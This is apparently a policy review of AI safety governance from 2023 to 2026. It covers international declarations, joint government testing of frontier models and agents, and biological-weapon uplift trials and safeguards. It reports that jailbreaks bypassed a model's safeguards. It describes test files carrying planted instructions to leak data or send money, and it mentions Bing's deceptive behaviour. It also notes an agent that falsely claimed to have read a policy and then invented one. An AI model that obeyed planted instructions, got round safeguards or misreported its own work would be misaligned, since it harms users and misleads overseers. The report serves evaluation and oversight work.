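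The team noted two approaches that may ease the dilemma. One is the if-then commitment, the idea behind the Seoul thresholds. The other requires developers to produce evidence of safety before they release a model. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on science had taken a similar view, concluding that the burden of proof should stay with the companies selling AI. An inconclusive test counts against release if the developer has to prove safety, whereas a threshold lets the developer continue until a test shows danger.

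*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds an objection to waiting that does not depend on speed. The available evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it was sometimes deceptive or openly aggressive, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect problems that nobody had an interest in documenting. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much a government should do about a risk with little evidence. Demonstrations are one way to reduce this bias, since outside groups can produce them without relying on company disclosure, but they are also a selected sample because the people who choose them tend to be worried about the risks.

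### The declarations of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The pledge allows a company to release a model without outside testing if it considers such testing inappropriate.

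The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and both companies had joined the statement on testing the following day. The coalition formally backing outside testing was therefore smaller in 2026 than in 2023, although the models had become far more capable. The promised incident alerts are more practical than anything in the Bletchley texts, but they do not cover Google and Meta, two of the largest developers.

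Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026). He addressed every country, including the two that had stayed out of the Paris Call, and set a deadline, which the Paris signatories had not. But the appeal has no signatories, and a Secretary-General cannot require a company to submit a model for testing or a government to examine one. Any such requirement would have to come from the framework, which member states have until November 2027 to write if they accept the timetable.

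## Joint testing by governments since 2024

Several governments had planned at Bletchley Park to share test results. Two of them did so for the first time in November 2024, when the British and American AI safety institutes published tests of a model that both had examined before Anthropic released it. In the same month, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which began its own joint exercises. The Network has since learned much about how to test models but has published very little about how dangerous any particular model is.

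### The British and American tests of late 2024

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

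The US and UK AI Safety Institutes began their joint testing with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. Each institute chose its own tasks and ran them separately, and the two then compared their methods and their interpretations of the results. The testing was joint only in a loose sense, and the headline of MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts the word in quotation marks. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it.

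Both institutes tested Sonnet's hacking, its skill at software and AI development, its biological capabilities and its safeguards, but only the American institute published its biology results. Its biology tests included more than a thousand multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The model did significantly worse than human experts at planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts when it could run analysis software, but much worse when it couldn't.

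For hacking, the US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. The British institute used 47 tasks, including 15 from a public competition and 32 that experts had written privately, partly to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. Reviewers graded the British tasks by the skill they required. An "apprentice" task, for example, was meant for someone with one to three years of professional experience. Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, a measure called pass@10.

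In December the institutes ran the same kind of tests on OpenAI's o1, but this time did not test safeguards. NIST's summaries *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give the main success rates. For the machine-learning tasks, a score of 0% means no improvement on the starting model and 100% means the best improvement by a human.

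| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking tasks (Cybench) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US machine-learning tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes disagreed about whether Sonnet was the best at hacking, but the difference in each case was a single task, which is too small to support strong conclusions. On Cybench, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 tasks (32.5%) and the best other model solved 14. On the British apprentice tasks, Sonnet solved five of 14 and the best other model solved four.

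The results for o1 look more contradictory, because the Americans found it ten points ahead of the best other model and the British found it ten points behind. o1's lead in the American tests came partly from three cryptography tasks that no other model solved. The British comparison covers only 13 tasks, so each score has a standard error (the typical error from using a small sample) of about 14 points. The comparison may also contain a mistake, because US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put o1's apprentice score at 36% in the results section of their technical report but at 46% in the summary of findings. The 46% figure would make the two models equal.

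The results of the safeguard tests were much clearer. Both institutes attacked Sonnet with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used public jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British institute used both public jailbreaks and its own, and routinely got past the safeguards.

British staff also gave Sonnet hints on some of the hacking tasks it had failed. On one apprentice-level task, they supplied the correct strategy and the skeleton of the code, but the model still could not write a working attack. This was stronger evidence of its limits than ten failures without hints, when it could have lacked only the right idea.

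The institutes acknowledged the limits of this work. They had the models for a short time and spent far less on each task than a human would have cost. Few of the British tasks required the skill of an experienced professional, and none required the skill of a state's hackers. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, which staff could only partly correct. In both technical reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate to release. They gave the companies their findings and left the decision about release to them.

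### The Network and its first exercises

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, is not a member.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "Safety", as the British and American institutes had done with theirs earlier that year. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the members also changed the network's mandate. A release from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, describes the new focus as helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*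 similarly describes a shift to the science underlying evaluations.

The Network had already moved in this direction before it changed its name, with a first exercise in November 2024 and a second in February 2025. The main lesson of the early exercises, quoted in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

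The February exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The models only had to hold conversations, and in the best category they behaved safely about 99% of the time. Results were much worse in the Network's later tests of agents, which plan their own steps and use tools.

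### The third exercise

The Network published the results of its third exercise on July 17, 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). A full paper, *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, followed in January 2026. All nine members other than the United States took part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on hacking.

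Singapore's strand tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, a total that UK AISI put at about 1,500. The languages included English, French and Mandarin Chinese, as well as Kiswahili, Telugu and others with less training data. In some tasks the user requested something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only by refusing. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent read contained a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real consequences.

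The larger, closed-weight model passed 57% of tasks in its best language and 46% on average. The smaller, open-weight model passed 35% in its best language and 23% on average. These results are not directly comparable with the 99% from the earlier exercise, because the models and topics differed, but the size of the drop suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

However, a low pass rate does not necessarily mean that an agent was dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In the English tests, about 30% of innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

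Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that the smaller model handled sensitive information better in Farsi than in English. After examining the agents' actions, the team concluded that the agents were worse at following the planted instructions in Farsi. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved, so a government that tested only today's models would be falsely reassured.

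Two other models judged every run, and people fluent in each language judged the same runs independently. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on about 23% of cases and the other on about 28%. The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, they judged it harmless when a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. They also tended to pass agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the humans counted as partial compliance.

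Human judgement was also an imperfect standard, because annotators sometimes disagreed about the same run and some tasks had no obvious right answer. For example, annotators had to decide whether sending a doctor a patient's data with the patient's name attached counts as a leak. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers settle such cases before they start marking.

### What went wrong in the hacking tests

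In the hacking strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see which affected the scores.

Doubling the token limit added almost no successes, even though Model E had run out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Transcripts showed that in 55% of attempts, its reasoning at one step was nearly identical to its reasoning at the step before. In one of these attempts, it wrote that it was giving up, kept going, and then wrote it again. Model F usually gave up long before reaching the limit. Seah and colleagues caution that stronger models may benefit more from extra tokens, so testers should check at what point extra tokens stop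 helping each new model.

The test software also caused some failures. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files and failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one InterCode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could have worked around most of the faults, and a keyword search is a crude way to count them. But such faults lower a model's score, so a dangerous model may look harmless.

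Even the write-up contains an error of this kind. The analysis shows that Model E did worse at higher temperatures (settings that make a model's output more random) and that Model F hardly changed, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. Testers who relied on the list to set up their own runs would adjust the wrong model.

UK AISI acknowledged that the exercise was more about method than results or capabilities. The tested models were not named, so officials could learn from the exercise how to run better tests, but not whether any product on the market was dangerous.

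### Why two governments get different results from one model

Korea and Singapore have produced the best evidence on whether AI agents leak sensitive data during routine work, when nobody is attacking them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) describes how the two countries' institutes tested the same three models on the same 11 office scenarios, such as registering a new employee or handling a refund. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each model, for 660 runs in total.

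The best model was fully safe in 57% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. It was both fully safe and fully correct in about 40% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's. With about 110 runs each, chance would produce a safety gap of more than 13 points only about one time in twenty, so the 22-point gap almost certainly has another cause. The institutes attributed it to differences in their set-up and scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it instructions and tools. They had agreed on the scenarios and main parameters, but each used its own servers, prompts and method of simulating a user. Both institutes still ranked the three models in the same order.

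This test improved on the Network's third exercise in several ways. The institutes wrote five to 15 specific conditions for each task, such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email". They also left out any condition that a run did not test, because an agent that fails to write an email cannot leak anything in it, and crediting it for safety would be misleading. For the weakest model in Korea's runs, this removed 82% of the safety conditions. Disagreement between the AI judge and humans was 18% on safety, somewhat lower than in the earlier exercise but still high.

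Some of the failures would have been hard to foresee. One agent could not open the company's policy on sharing data. It reported that it had read the policy, then made one up and followed that.

In the third exercise, the choice of benchmark affected scores more than anything else the testers varied. In one set of runs, the models succeeded in 57% to 68% of attempts on InterCode but only 8% to 11% on Cybench. Two governments could test the same model's hacking ability in good faith and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different tasks.

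Scores also depend on how successes are counted. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its average success rate is 20%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In the third exercise, a model solved about half of the InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others. Two institutes could therefore publish very different scores for identical runs if one reported the average and the other reported pass@10. Pass@10 is the better measure when an attacker can try again with little effort or risk, while the average is better when the first failure would raise an alarm.

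Even a single institute can get different results for the same model. In November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57% on the US institute's machine-learning tasks. A month later, when the institute used it as a comparison for o1, it scored no more than 49%. Between the two tests, the institute had raised the number of attempts from five to ten, allowed more messages in each attempt and added a limit on computing time. No one tried to measure how these changes affected the scores, but even an eight-point drop is almost as large as Sonnet's lead over other models in November.

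### Which settings governments have to share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It distinguishes how testers obtain a model's answers from how they score them. Under the guide, scoring should always be the same, so institutes need to share their criteria and their graders, whether human or AI.

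The purpose of a joint test determines whether institutes should share prompts and other settings. To check another government's result, an institute should use the same prompts, tools, temperature, number of attempts and budget. It also needs the exact versions of the model and test code, and must know whether the safeguards were on. The company hosting the model can also affect the result, because one provider may run a compressed version or let the model process less text at once.

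Identical settings are a poor way to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold back another. The guide therefore allows testers to adapt their methods to each model if they record what they tried. It recommends adjusting prompts on one set of tasks and reporting scores from a separate set. Otherwise testers may develop a method that works well only on the tasks they used to adjust it, which the guide calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

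This distinction affects how a government should treat conflicting test results. If one institute gets a model to complete a cyberattack and another doesn't, the success, if genuine, shows that the model has the capability, and averaging the two results would hide that. Korea and Singapore were measuring how often agents behave safely, so neither of their figures overrides the other. Each figure describes the model in one set-up, and a company that deploys it with different software may get a different figure.

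### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus. It agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also check transcripts for problems, consider different languages and cultures, and write their main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. The faults in the third exercise show that following this advice takes work, even though it seems uncontroversial.

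Members had not settled five questions: whether a test should start from a risk model (roughly, a threat scenario), what to prioritise with limited money and staff, how much to publish, how flexible a template for reports should be, and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it. The question about risk models matters most for dangerous capabilities, because without a risk model a score measures only performance.

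Some members have since proposed answers in three papers published around a meeting in Seoul in July, which are described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons and details of jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

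The Seoul meeting produced guidance and discussion but no fourth exercise. The guide does not cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, safeguards, propensity or human uplift. Members plan to work on agents next.

### Whether method has to come first

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They were not criticising the Network, but it provides neither. The Network also falls short of a 2023 proposal by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues for an international consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators, which would divide the testing work and help coordinate responses to dangerous results. The Network brings together governments instead, and its exercises have not led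 to any coordinated response.

The Network's defenders can reply that shared rules are useless until governments can reproduce one another's results. The test by Korea and Singapore supports this argument. If a treaty had required an agent to be fully safe in at least half of its runs, the best model would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea, giving its developer a reason to prefer testing in Singapore. The faults in the hacking strand are another reason for caution, particularly about naming models, because a developer could fairly complain if governments published a low score that came partly from a misnamed file.

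This reply justifies waiting before governments set common numerical limits, but not withholding every conclusion until the methods agree. In 2024 the British and American institutes attacked Sonnet's safeguards with different jailbreaks and no common protocol, and both bypassed them. They named the model and told its developer before release. Korea and Singapore got very different scores but agreed on which model was safest and which was least safe. Governments can most reasonably act on findings that hold across different methods, and the Network could publish these for named models while it continues to work on the rest.

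The method-first approach is also slow. Twenty months passed between the Network's first exercise and its first guide, and the guide still omits the kinds of test most directly relevant to serious harm. Following the French advice about decisions would help. Participants learned a great deal about running tests from the third exercise, but no government was waiting for its results before making a decision.

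### The role of the United States

The United States hosted the San Diego meeting and was still listed as a member in July 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Its stated aims include promoting innovation and countering authoritarian influence. The United Kingdom is the Network's coordinator for 2026.

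American influence on the joint exercises is strongest on methods. The third exercise used CAISI's version of Cybench, and the Network's guide builds on draft guidelines from NIST. The guide also refers evaluators to a paper on analysing test logs that the British and American institutes wrote together. But the United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise. It tests frontier models at home under separate agreements with developers.

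Other governments can't easily make up for its absence, because they need American companies' permission to test unreleased models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the UK AISI would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute still had some access, and its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* includes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. But this access is a weak basis for joint testing, because a company can grant it for one model and refuse it for the next.

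On October 13, 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership. They agreed to share information about the risks and capabilities of frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two countries' institutes can agree on tasks and settings before they start testing, as Korea and Singapore did, but they will still have to ask the developer for access to any unreleased American model.

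## Tests for help with biological weapons and the safeguards they triggered in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI did the same with one of its products in July. Neither company had shown that its model would give such help. The tests behind these decisions immediately affected how products were released, unlike the governments' joint exercises. A laboratory trial run that summer later found that beginners with AI completed the work no more often than beginners without it.

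### Testing without making a weapon

Testers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they test parts of the work. Some questions test what a model knows, such as how a biological threat gets from an idea to a release. Others are about how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong, which is closer to what a struggling amateur would need. The model answers both kinds without a human user.

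In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how useful it was. They can follow up on a partly correct answer, as an attacker would, but they have to guess how much it would have helped a beginner. Uplift trials avoid that guess by having beginners do the work themselves. In most trials that companies run before release, participants write plans or answer questions and do no laboratory work.

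Anthropic sorts its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test is easy enough that a model which fails it is clearly below the danger level, while a rule-in test is hard enough that a model which passes it has clearly reached that level. Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests. Passing one leaves it unclear whether a model is dangerous, and both companies made their 2025 decisions under that uncertainty.

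### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known set of troubleshooting questions is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Several of them work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. The version in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, 172 of them with an image.

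Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight et al., *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

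Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them, according to METR (2026). Scores have kept rising. Of the models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models).

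The low expert score partly reflects the test's strict scoring. A virologist who missed one true statement out of five scored zero on that question, and in a real laboratory would probably have asked a colleague. When OpenAI used 350 of SecureBio's virology questions, apparently in an easier format, the average human score was 40%, and even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat that. Models outscored people in both versions, but the margin depends heavily on the scoring.

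### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the weapons threshold for level 3 if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023. The policy required level 3 protections unless Anthropic had established that a model was "sufficiently far below" this threshold. The policy already included this "cannot rule out" standard before Claude Opus 4 existed.

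The evidence on Opus 4 included a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the internet-only group, 42% to the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% to the group with Opus 4. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the internet-only group's to get an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Based on its threat analysis, Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk.

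These numbers put Opus 4 within the acceptable range, but Anthropic still declined to clear it, which was reasonable for such a small trial. The scores had margins of 11 to 13 points, and if the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9, outside that range. But with that control group, the trial could not have shown that a model was dangerous either. The upper limit was five times the internet group's score, or 125%, which no group could reach. Anthropic's alternative limit, apparently a gain of 80 percentage points, was also impossible to reach because the largest possible gain was 75.

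Other results were more concerning. Anthropic had models carry out two long virology tasks as agents, and treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. With five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4 differed little from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model had also beaten the expert baseline, and Anthropic had released it without level 3 protections.

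The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of content related to biological weapons. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic also paid researchers to find universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. To protect the model's parameters from theft, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

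Anthropic moved early partly to gain experience running these protections before it was certain they were needed. It called the decision provisional and reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed the model didn't require them.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, on July 17, 2025. The company treated the model as having "High" biological capability, which under its policy means that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

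Most of ChatGPT agent's test results were unremarkable. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. The clearest advance was in finding obscure information. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required searching the literature, and ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts also tested a version without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but found wrong details that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

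OpenAI based the decision on a judgement about the trend rather than on any single result. It argued that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. The reasoning is sound, but outsiders cannot check such a judgement as easily as a score.

OpenAI then tested whether the product would help novices answer questions about two biological agents. On one agent, participants averaged 50.5% with the product and 44.7% without it. On the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. The study was designed to detect a large effect and found none. But OpenAI ran it as a test of its safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the model could help without them.

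Those safeguards covered all of the product's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked them for dangerous content. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. It gave its next flagship model, GPT-5, the same precautionary rating in August.

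### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Carrying out an experiment is much harder than writing a plan for one, and until 2025 almost nobody had measured how much harder. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, and that both groups did surprisingly well at the basic procedures. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran another pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to alter bacteria to produce a marker substance.

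The research organisation Active Site ran the first large trial between June and August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

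The five tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The AI group used the leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 when it was released in August. The companies' safety classifiers were turned off.

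Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the true effect could have been anything from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

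The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The work proved much harder, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task with AI was 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. For completing all three core tasks, the same model's estimate was only 1.3 times the rate without AI, so the trial gives no sign that the advantage compounds across tasks. Compounding could make an advantage of this size matter, since 1.4 multiplied by itself three times is about 2.7. The AI group did get further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

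### Why high scores and small effects can both be true

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks with models of roughly the same generation. The 57 participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised their average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the virologists' score. AI helped novices a lot on computer-based tasks but only a little in the laboratory in the same year, so better models cannot explain the difference.

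Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, describing the problem in technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and put them into words. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Even in the computer-based study, models working alone often outscored novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of what the models could do.

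Novices are also bad at spotting wrong answers. When participants in the laboratory trial had to choose DNA fragments, models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

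Biologists usually call this last kind of skill tacit knowledge, and they disagree about how much protection it gives. Most participants without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although the researchers had expected this task to depend heavily on skills learned from a mentor. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. A later analysis of the Active Site transcripts, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), supports this view. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so participants' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The obstacle created by models' mistakes will shrink with each release, although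 nobody has shown that novices would succeed more often with better advice.

The high scores are a reason to keep testing models and to add safeguards before release, but they do not show that amateurs can now make weapons. The laboratory result casts doubt on such claims about models from 2025, but it is weak evidence about later models or more skilled users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting uplift separately for lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. People with some training may gain more than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer. OpenAI's outside experts also expected them to gain more.

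Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### The "cannot rule out" standard

The case for acting before anyone has proved danger rests partly on the evidence dilemma that Bengio's team described. Active Site published its results nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, and by then Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. If the company had waited for proof, the proof would have concerned a model that it had already replaced. The case also rests on unequal harms, because a missing safeguard could contribute to a pandemic, while an unnecessary one annoys some biologists and uses extra computing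 power. In *Risky Business*, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's rating as a practice for other developers to follow.

Critics can object that no company can ever meet this standard, since no set of tests can rule out every route to harm. If a company must rule out every route before releasing a model without extra safeguards, every capable model will fail and the tests will become a formality. The Opus 4 decision seems to support this objection, because the model stayed under the limit in the planning trial and Anthropic still could not clear it for release without those safeguards.

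But Anthropic did not demand absolute proof. On the same day, it cleared Claude Sonnet 4, whose dangerous errors were less worrying because it gave less help overall, and it ruled out the need for level 4 protections on Opus 4. In practice, a model met the standard if it was comfortably below a threshold, and weaker models could do that. The objection becomes more convincing as models improve, because fewer of them will be comfortably below a threshold that concerns novices. Once every new frontier model gets the same rating, the quality of the safeguards matters more than the capability score.

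In hindsight, the companies probably introduced the safeguards before AI models could give novices much help with laboratory work. The upper end of the laboratory estimate, 2.6 times, is slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic regarded as acceptable, though the estimate applies to a typical task and not to the whole path to a weapon. The result doesn't make the decisions wrong, because neither company could have known it at the time.

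A more serious weakness is that the thresholds use terms such as "significantly assist" and "meaningfully help", which have no agreed numerical meaning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies, and all got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. A company that can act without proof can also choose not to act and give little explanation. It can also avoid the question by not running the hardest tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

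"Cannot rule out" is a defensible standard for measures that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, such as classifiers. It is a much weaker reason to halt development, because the evidence needed to lift the halt might never become available. Even for classifiers, a company should say what result would let it remove them. Anthropic promised to reconsider, but Opus 4 was already under the 2.8 limit, so it is unclear what further result would have been enough.

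### Governments and biological testing in late 2026

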